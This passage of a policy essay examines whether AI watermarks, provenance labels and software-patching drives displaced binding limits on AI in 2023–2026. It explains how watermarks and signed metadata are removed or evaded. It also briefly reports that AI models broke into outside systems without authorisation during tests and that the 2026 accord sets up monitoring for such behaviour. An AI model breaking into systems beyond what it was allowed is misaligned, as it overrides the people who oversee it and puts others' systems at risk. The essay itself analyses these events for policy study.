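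An exemption can also weaken a rule over time even if nobody widens it. The 2026 ban doesn't cover purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country or organisation of concern is involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. This line made sense when most of the difficulty lay in the laboratory, but as AI improves, more of the dangerous work could happen before the ban applies. The policy calls for the White House science office to convene a group to monitor this. It also requires a review of the whole policy at least every four years, though AI models could change a great deal between reviews.

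## Watermarks and provenance labels in place of limits on generative media models

Labels on AI-made pictures, voices and videos are a defence, even when the law requires them, because they help people recognise such media without limiting what anyone can make. Since 2023, companies and governments have promised a lot of labelling but few limits on the models themselves, which raises the question of whether labels took the place of limits.

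### How watermarks, signed metadata and detectors work

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a list of likely ones. In one common method of watermarking text, the developer uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary into two random halves, then makes the model slightly favour one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can recreate the split and count the words from the favoured halves. In ordinary text, about 100 of every 200 words would come from those halves. If 140 do, the text is almost certainly watermarked, because that many would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 million texts.

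Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. A 50-word post with the same proportion has 35 favoured words, which chance produces about once in 300 posts. A platform that used this cut-off on a million posts written by people would wrongly flag about 3,300. Paraphrasing also weakens the signal. If rewriting half of the 200-word text leaves only 120 favoured words, chance would produce as many about once in 350 texts.

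Picture watermarks follow the same principle. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes software that makes tiny changes to the pixels of a finished picture. Many generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, so a developer can also hide a pattern in the noise, though this takes more computing power. Edits can destroy these signals too. Meta has said heavy cropping may remove its watermark, according to EBU Spotlight.

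Signed metadata is a record of a file's origin and later edits, attached to the file. Under C2PA, a standard from an industry coalition, the program that makes a picture adds this record along with a cryptographic signature that no longer matches if anyone changes the record. Cameras can use the same standard to show that a photograph is authentic. The signature is hard to forge, but a forger can take a screenshot, which contains none of the metadata. Many platforms also strip metadata when people upload a file. A missing signature therefore proves little, especially since most real photographs don't have one either.

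A detector works without the AI company's help. Its developer trains it on real and AI-made pictures until it can tell them apart by traces that people can't see. It may fail on pictures from a new generator, and it raises false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 pictures on a site are AI fakes, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of real pictures. It will flag 90 fakes and 495 real pictures, so about 85 per cent of the pictures it flags will be real.

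Watermarks and metadata also depend on whoever runs the generator. Someone who downloads an open model can switch off its watermark or pick a model that never had one.

### The promises and the limits under discussion

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-made pictures and sound. Stricter rules were under discussion at the time. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested to the Senate that the government license the most capable models, although fake pictures were not his main reason. The pledges did not include licensing, but the demand for rules continued. That October, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government and told officials to write guidance on watermarks. President Trump revoked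 the order in January 2025, ending both the reporting duty and the official support for labels.

In February 2024, 20 companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They promised to work on provenance and detection, but not to ban or remove such content. That May, a US Senate committee approved a bill to prohibit deceptive AI-made media about federal candidates, along with a milder bill that only required disclaimers on political ads. Neither became law. If senators had preferred labels to a ban, the disclaimer bill should have passed, so opposition to any new federal rule on political speech is a likelier explanation. The accord could still have made both bills seem unnecessary, as modest voluntary programmes did for strict environmental rules in the surveys by Malhotra and colleagues.

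The Federal Communications Commission did impose one restriction that month, eight days before the companies signed in Munich. It ruled that callers may not use AI voices in robocalls without the recipient's consent. The ruling followed a robocall in which a fake Biden voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary.

The European Union has dealt with deepfakes through disclosure since the first draft of its AI Act in 2021, so it never retreated from a general ban. Article 50 of the final Act requires companies that provide generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format. Anyone who uses such a system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. As Rijsbosch and colleagues explain, open-source systems are not exempt, but the duty applies to finished systems such as apps, not to the models inside them. A voluntary code of practice,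 announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), sets out how companies can comply.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | Commission publishes the final code |
| 2 August 2026 | EU duties begin for new generative systems and for deepfakes; California's transparency law takes effect |
| 2 December 2026 | Older systems must mark their output in the EU; EU ban on AI tools for making sexual images without consent begins |
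| 2 February 2027 | Companies that signed the code must let people check watermarks without trying each company's detector |

The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that the extra time for older systems did not postpone the duty to disclose deepfakes. Travers Smith, another law firm, says nobody has to go back and mark content from before August.

California offers the best case for displacement. Its AI Transparency Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, requires large AI providers to put hidden marks in pictures, video and sound, let users add a visible label, and offer a free detector. Ten days later, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. His office announced the veto alongside a list of 17 AI bills he had recently signed, including the Transparency Act.

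A watermark does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so anyone who accepted the list as a reason to drop SB 1047 was compensating excessively. But Newsom gave other reasons, including that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", which is the lulling argument. The list may have been political cover for a decision he would have made anyway.

### How often AI content gets a label

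Before the EU duties began, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators. Only 19 added a machine-readable mark, most commonly metadata, which is easy to remove. Four always put a visible label on the picture, and another five did so but let users avoid it, for example by paying. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models on their own sites used hidden marks, compared with two of the ten systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models. Developers that marked pictures on their own sites often left other companies' apps to add their own marks, and many of those apps didn't.

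Platforms then have to read the marks. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-made pictures and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. In a second test in March 2026, it posted more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 14 per cent (15 of 105).

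Part of the problem is that companies use different marks. Meta helps run the C2PA coalition but did not appear to add C2PA metadata to images made by its own AI. It used another standard tag, which Instagram could read but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not read, according to IPTC, the press body that maintains the tag.

These tests probably overstate how well the system works, because all the pictures came from companies that had promised to help, and someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that adds no mark. AI Forensics looked at ordinary search results in 2025 and found labels on about half of the TikTok posts with AI imagery. On Instagram it found labels on 23 per cent of such posts, but the sample was only 13 posts.

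New laws have not yet made AI-generated content reliably detectable. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS checked 13 large AI providers and found that seven had no dedicated public detector, although California's law already required one. Only one of the other six providers' detectors recognised every picture from its own company's generator. Text watermarks are also fragile. MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* reports that a free tool for removing the watermark from Claude's writing appeared within 24 hours of Anthropic introducing it.

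The 2026 midterm elections tested AI labels under patchy rules. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70 per cent of them did not disclose the use of AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

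The true share without a disclaimer may be higher than 70 per cent. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the researchers found ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers, which makes labelled ads easier to find. But a missing disclaimer was often legal. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws. The 70 per cent is also not a measure of deception, because some of the videos used AI only as a substitute for stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate.

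*Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a more dramatic figure that deserves less weight. Resemble AI, which sells detection tools, produced the figure in a study of commercial ads. Its detector flagged one in 11 files. If the detector wrongly flagged 5 per cent of ordinary files, about half of the 3,379 would be false alarms.

### What labels do to unlabelled pictures

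A label can work on the item that carries it and still mislead people about unlabelled items. In a 2020 study of fact-checking, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe headlines without a warning, which they called the implied truth effect. This is a form of risk compensation, in which people become less sceptical because they think somebody else has checked.

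The effect also appears with AI pictures. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI-made or AI-altered pictures. In two of the three groups, three of those six pictures carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated how likely it was that each event had really happened, from 0 to 1. Either label lowered a picture's rating by about 0.09. Pictures without a label were rated 0.019 higher.

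On these figures, if a platform labels a share p of fakes, the labelled ones lower average belief in fakes by 0.091p and the unlabelled ones raise it by 0.019(1 − p), so labels help overall only when p is above about 17 per cent. LinkedIn's 67 per cent is well above that, but Instagram's 14 per cent is slightly below it. The threshold is rough. For unlabelled AI pictures alone, the increase was 0.011 and not statistically significant. Using that figure would lower the threshold to about 11 per cent. People who see few labels may also be less reassured by them.

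The participants may have been right to trust unlabelled pictures more. Half of all the pictures were authentic, but once three of the AI pictures had labels, two-thirds of the unlabelled ones were authentic (six of nine). Nobody told the participants these proportions, but a small increase in trust was in the right direction and could be rational offsetting.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge true and false news posts, some with AI-made pictures and some with human-made ones. Labels slightly helped people recognise false posts with AI pictures, which they judged correctly 84.9 per cent of the time with a label and 82.1 per cent without. But people who saw labels were more likely to believe false posts with human-made pictures, and less likely to believe true posts with labelled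 AI pictures. This was excessive compensation, because an AI label describes how a picture was made, not whether the claim beside it is true. Across all the posts, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found both problems again in a larger pair of experiments with 11,044 people. Labelling only some AI pictures made the rest look more authentic, and labels lowered belief in posts even when the claims were true.

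Results for text are less consistent. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels made a representative sample of British adults think an article was less accurate but had limited wider effects. The Debrief describes an experiment with over 400 people in which labels made correct science posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports that labels did not make policy messages less persuasive to more than 1,500 Americans, even though most believed the labels.

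Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a genuine photograph or an AI imitation. Many who saw the genuine photograph thought it was synthetic, and labels did little to correct such mistakes.

All of these experiments measure what viewers believe, and none tested whether labels reduce support for banning deepfakes. There is some reason to expect that they do, because people can see labels, unlike software patches, and visibility is one of Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation. Labels are also popular. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 76 per cent of those who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms. A legislator could therefore expect voters to like a labelling law whether or not it protects them.

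### Sexual deepfakes

A label is almost useless to someone whose face appears in a fake sexual picture, because viewers often already know that it is fake and the humiliation is the same. Governments have therefore treated these pictures differently from the start. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to cover fakes in 2019, four years before the White House pledges, and many other states followed. In May 2025, the federal Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

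These laws punish platforms that keep the pictures up and people who share them. The rules began to target AI systems more directly after users of the social network X started asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. The pictures spread widely in early January 2026. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X first limited its image tool to paying subscribers, then said it would stop the tool from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

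Marks had not prevented any of this. Rijsbosch and colleagues had found machine-readable metadata in xAI's images the year before. Better labelling would have told viewers something most of them already knew.

The EU responded with a ban, in effect since 2 December, on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for failing to mark AI output is €15 million or 3 per cent. The ban and the marking duty for older systems took effect on the same day, so European legislators evidently did not think labels made a ban unnecessary.

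### Whether labels displaced limits

Watermarks and provenance labels did not replace limits on AI-generated sexual images. Labels address deception, so progress on them gave legislators little reason to worry less about the abuse that those limits target. The Grok case also suggests that a sufficiently shocking failure can lead to a restriction even where companies have spent years promising better labels.

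Displacement is most plausible for election deepfakes, because a label and a ban can address the same deception. By June 2026, more than 30 American states had laws on AI-made media in political ads, and disclaimer rules were the most common kind, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. But Texas started with a ban, making it a crime in 2019 to publish some deepfake videos shortly before an election if they were intended to hurt a candidate. A Texas bill to require AI disclosures in political ads, which The Texas Tribune (2026) describes, passed one chamber in 2025 but did not become law. California's 2019 law combined a ban with labeling, prohibiting deceptive fakes of candidates in the 60 days before an election unless they carried a disclosure.

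American free-speech law also favours labels. In 2024, California banned some deceptive election deepfakes outright, but a federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down the following year. A legislator who saw this may settle for a disclaimer even if she thinks disclaimers do very little. She would be giving up on a ban because she expects it to lose in court, which isn't risk compensation.

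No ban on image generators came close to passing, so labels did not displace one. The generators were already popular and many were free to download, so a ban might have failed to gain support even without the promises of 2023. Developers have sometimes held back a model even when its output was watermarked. In March 2024, OpenAI announced a voice-cloning model that watermarked its recordings, but withheld it from the general public because of the risk of misuse.

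Comparing states' election laws could test whether labels displace bans. If they do, states that passed a disclaimer law should be less likely to pass a ban afterwards than similar states with no disclaimer law. But alarm about deepfakes makes both laws more likely, which would hide some of the displacement. Court rulings would help separate the two effects. If a court struck down a state's disclaimer law and interest in a ban then revived, with no new scandal to explain it, the labels had probably been reducing that interest.

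## Patching drives and the debate over licensing AI in 2026

In 2026 the United States had a patching drive, Project Glasswing, and several plans for reviewing or licensing AI models. Between April and early December, the binding proposals stalled or were replaced by voluntary ones, but the officials who resisted binding rules mostly gave reasons other than better defences.

### The alarm over Mythos

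When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that one had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Project Glasswing gave defenders the model first, but the White House remained concerned. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying a process under which companies would release such models only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

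The same news raised demand for defence. Lawfare reported that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, was considering shorter deadlines for patching, and that a British security official had warned of a coming "vulnerability patch wave". According to Breaking Defense (2026), Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, saw "huge opportunity" in models like Mythos and thought that people were patching far too slowly. An official with these views has reason to want defenders to use the models, but not to feel safe.

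Mythos wasn't the only reason for the plans to review new models. One person told Axios that a framework for Pentagon-led testing was in the works before the model appeared (Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026)). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported on 5 May that some officials already wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block their release. Officials were therefore considering the weaker option before Glasswing had achieved much. Even in June, almost none of the flaws Glasswing had found had a patch, according to Schneier.

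David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, came closest to using defence as an argument against alarm. *AI Reshapes Cybersecurity Offense and Defense, Says US Advisor David Sacks* (2026) reports his view that models like OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are not doomsday devices, because they discover existing flaws rather than create new ones. He expected a large upgrade cycle as organisations fixed those flaws. But he wanted defenders to have the models before attackers did, and Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* describes him as accepting a staggered release for models like Mythos. This position is close to Toner's case for using the adaptation buffer.

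### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

By 20 May the White House had invited technology executives to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next day. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft of the order, most of which directed agencies to harden the government's own systems. Under one section, developers could voluntarily give the government and selected partners access to a powerful model up to 90 days before release, so that defenders could find and patch flaws in advance. The draft stated that nothing in that section authorised a mandatory licence.

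Trump called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Sacks had phoned him that morning to warn that voluntary review could turn into licensing in practice. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks also feared that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke with Trump, while Semafor reported that OpenAI had supported the order. Some people gave Nextgov/FCW another explanation, that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026).

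If Trump or his advisers had seen hardening as a substitute for restriction, they could have kept the hardening and dropped the review. Instead, a dispute over the review, a very mild restriction, delayed the whole order for 12 days. The hardening was delayed because it was in the same document as the review, not because anyone had become complacent.

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the early-access period had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention that companies recently released six models in three months. At that rate, reviewers would have about six models at a time with a 90-day period and about two with a 30-day period, but the shorter period would give defenders a third as long to prepare.

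The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would find flaws and help distribute patches. It also called for easier access to security tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It provided no new money, but directed budget officials to find out whether existing grant programmes had "available and relevant funding" for AI tools that detect flaws. CISA, which was responsible for much of this work, also faced the proposed $700 million cut. If the government had been relying on defence in place of restrictions, it would presumably have spent more on defence.

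Glasswing may have influenced the order more by providing a template than by offering reassurance. The order lets officials and developers choose "trusted partners" to use a powerful model early and protect critical infrastructure, much as Anthropic did in April. But Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had already called for a similar period of early testing, so the idea may not have come from Glasswing.

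The administration did connect defence with light regulation, in a way that is easy to mistake for risk compensation. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), called for the best and safest technology to be "deployed rapidly to defeat any and all threats". On this argument, a licence would delay tools that defenders need. The argument might be wrong, but people could make it just as easily whether they were terrified of AI-assisted attacks or thought the patches had dealt with them.

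Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without a settled process, the White House would improvise its response to the next scare. Before the end of June, the government had ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two models and then lifted the order.

### The Senate in September

By September, the alarm had spread beyond criminals to the AI models themselves. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems without authorisation during tests, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Patches can keep out both human and AI intruders, but they don't address the loss of control over the models.

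Senators responded with proposals for binding rules. One draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But the main bipartisan talks, led by Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had stalled by 29 September. Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

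That day Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a narrower bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

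Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He said that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", that federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws, and that the country was in a race with China. He also said he shared the concerns about safety. None of his objections was that better defences had made the board unnecessary.

Another of Warner's bills, on cybersecurity in health care, passed the Senate and went to the House, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026), published on 1 October. Although this defensive bill advanced and the restrictive one failed, Warner wanted both, so for him at least they weren't substitutes. The Senate also passed his bill on customer service at the tax agency, which suggests that it was letting through bills that met little objection.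 The health care bill fits that description, since securing hospitals doesn't delay any company's product.

### The White House accord

While Warner was losing on the Senate floor, Trump was having lunch with the heads of the AI industry. That afternoon the White House published its Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the president's new name for AI). Trump signed it with Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk.

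According to Mascellino, the accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether the models behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should make sure that the company fixes any problems they find. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards.

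The accord has no penalties and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). One clause allows that it "may make sense" over time to turn the steps into laws or regulations.

| Proposal | Government's power before release | Binding? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassett's process, May | Developers prove a model safe first | Probably | Absent from the leaked draft order |
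| Draft order, May | Up to 90 days' access | No | Trump cancelled the signing |
| Signed order, June | Up to 30 days' access | No | Took effect |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Block unsafe models | Yes | No agreement before the election |
| Warner's bill, September | At least 45 days' access | Yes | Cruz objected |
| White House accord, September | None | No | Six companies signed |

Surveys by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz suggest that a modest programme like this can weaken support for strict rules, especially when a whole industry joins. The accord came close to covering the whole industry. Six leading American companies joined, including bitter rivals, but foreign developers did not.

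Some politicians presented it as an alternative to law. When reporters asked about legislation, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's "robust internal controls" and did not commit to a bill. The vice president advocated working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". But Trump's circle had resisted regulation all year, so its support for strict rules had little room to fall.

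The most relevant reactions came from people who had wanted binding rules. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked that day whether companies heading for the biggest share offerings in history would regulate themselves. In a newspaper article, Hawley called for mandatory testing. Thom Tillis, a Republican, wanted the industry to work out which self-imposed rules it could accept, followed by some form of certification. Amodei, who had just signed the accord, called it "a start". None of them seemed to think the problem was solved, although they had had only a few hours to change their minds.

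The accord also came too late to explain that day's failures in the Senate. Everett and Gold published their story about the stalled talks before dawn, and Cruz objected to Warner's bill before the White House released the accord's text. Almost three weeks earlier, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) had described a split over how far to go. Senators may have known that a meeting was coming and waited for it, but the delay had plenty of other reasons.

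Nor did demand for regulation visibly fall afterwards. Polls in October found slightly more support than in the previous December. Three days after the signing, industry leaders were bracing for a Congress controlled by Democrats, according to *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026), so they evidently didn't think the accord had settled the matter. The accord could still have affected legislators, but nobody held a vote that would have shown this. If the 60 senators needed to overcome a filibuster had been ready to back a binding bill, and a quarter of them had decided the accord was enough, the bill would have had only 45 votes.

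By early December, the accord had done little to bring about binding rules. The administration was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but the strictest federal proposals were still bills. The accord was only two months old, however, and the voluntary pledges of July 2023 came three months before President Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests. Biden was also more willing to regulate than Trump, so whether voluntary commitments lead to binding rules may depend largely on who is in office when companies sign them.

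### From the PHP patches to the cryptography warning

On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

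A senator could use this episode to argue for or against licensing AI. Defenders with AI found the flaws and, as far as anyone could tell by then, fixed them in time. But some of the world's best-known websites had to restrict access because of attackers who might also have AI.

Trump's position shifted slightly in the following weeks. In mid-September he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His acceptance of guardrails is compatible with his opposition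 to robust regulation if by guardrails he meant something like the accord. If patching had made him complacent, he should have become less interested in guardrails as the year went on, but his language became more favorable to them.

In a more ambitious proposal on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Risk compensation would be part of this rule, because better safeguards would allow a company to build a more capable system. This offsetting would be rational if the safeguards were as good as the companies claimed, but if the companies overrated them, the rule would permit systems it was meant to hold back.

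The limits also need a measure of capability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could then stay within the limit by that measure while its systems grew more dangerous.

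On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms and withheld the methods. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American "post-quantum" standards were not affected. Both brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. On 2 December, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch.

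Here one threat led the companies both to restrict what they published and to harden their systems. The secrecy is useful because replacing cryptography takes a long time. The episode could help either side of the licensing debate. Both companies told the government first, though no law required it, and an opponent of licensing could cite this as proof that voluntary cooperation works. A supporter could answer that the country shouldn't depend on two companies choosing to cooperate.

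### Why restriction stayed weak

Trump and Cruz both gave competition with China as a reason for caution, and they may well have meant it. But competition is an odd objection to the draft order in May, since a company that feared falling behind could have declined to take part. An agreement with China would also reduce the fear of losing the race. In the week of the accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)). He said in November that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details. If those guardrails take shape and the White House still opposes binding rules at home, competition with China will look more like a justification for that opposition than the cause of it.

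Lobbying best explains the events of 21 May, because the calls came just before the cancellation and the order returned with a shorter early-access period. Semafor's sources thought the calls worked because some officials already wanted faster AI development. The Next Web says review plans tend to come back weaker after the industry complains, though it describes the 90-day review as mandatory, which the leaked text contradicts. The industry was divided. OpenAI backed the May order, and by mid-September technology executives were publicly asking for regulation while Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act (ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026)).

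That points to ideology. One of Axios' sources said that Trump "just hates regulation", and the June order opens with a rejection of burdensome rules that would hold back innovation. But that same month, his government cut off foreign users' access to two Anthropic models, a severe restriction. Trump's supporters were also divided. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others in Trump's movement had urged the president to make testing mandatory.

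Deadlock explains Congress's record better than the White House's, because the White House could act alone. Warner said he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress could stand still, yet the senators could not agree on who should judge a model's safety or what should happen to state laws. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a similar point about transparency and auditing requirements. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can agree on these requirements, yet the federal government had still taken no concrete action on them.

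These explanations are compatible, and none depends on anyone having felt safer because of a patch. Risk compensation is still possible, though. Politicians seldom announce that they feel reassured, and most of what is known about the calls to Trump comes from anonymous sources, so a lobbyist could have mentioned Glasswing without the public hearing of it. A senator who had become less worried would also have had no need to say so while the talks were stalled.

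The order of events over these eight months is enough to show that the accord didn't cause the talks to stall. The record also shows that alarm over Mythos raised interest in patching and in review at the same time. It can't show whether a licence would have had a better chance without Glasswing, because the model and the patching drive arrived together and the evidence comes from only one country. The new Congress that meets in January 2027 will separate some of the explanations. Trump will still be president, and the rivalry with China and the companies' lobbying will continue, so if a binding bill reaches his desk, deadlock in the old Congress was probably a large part of the problem.
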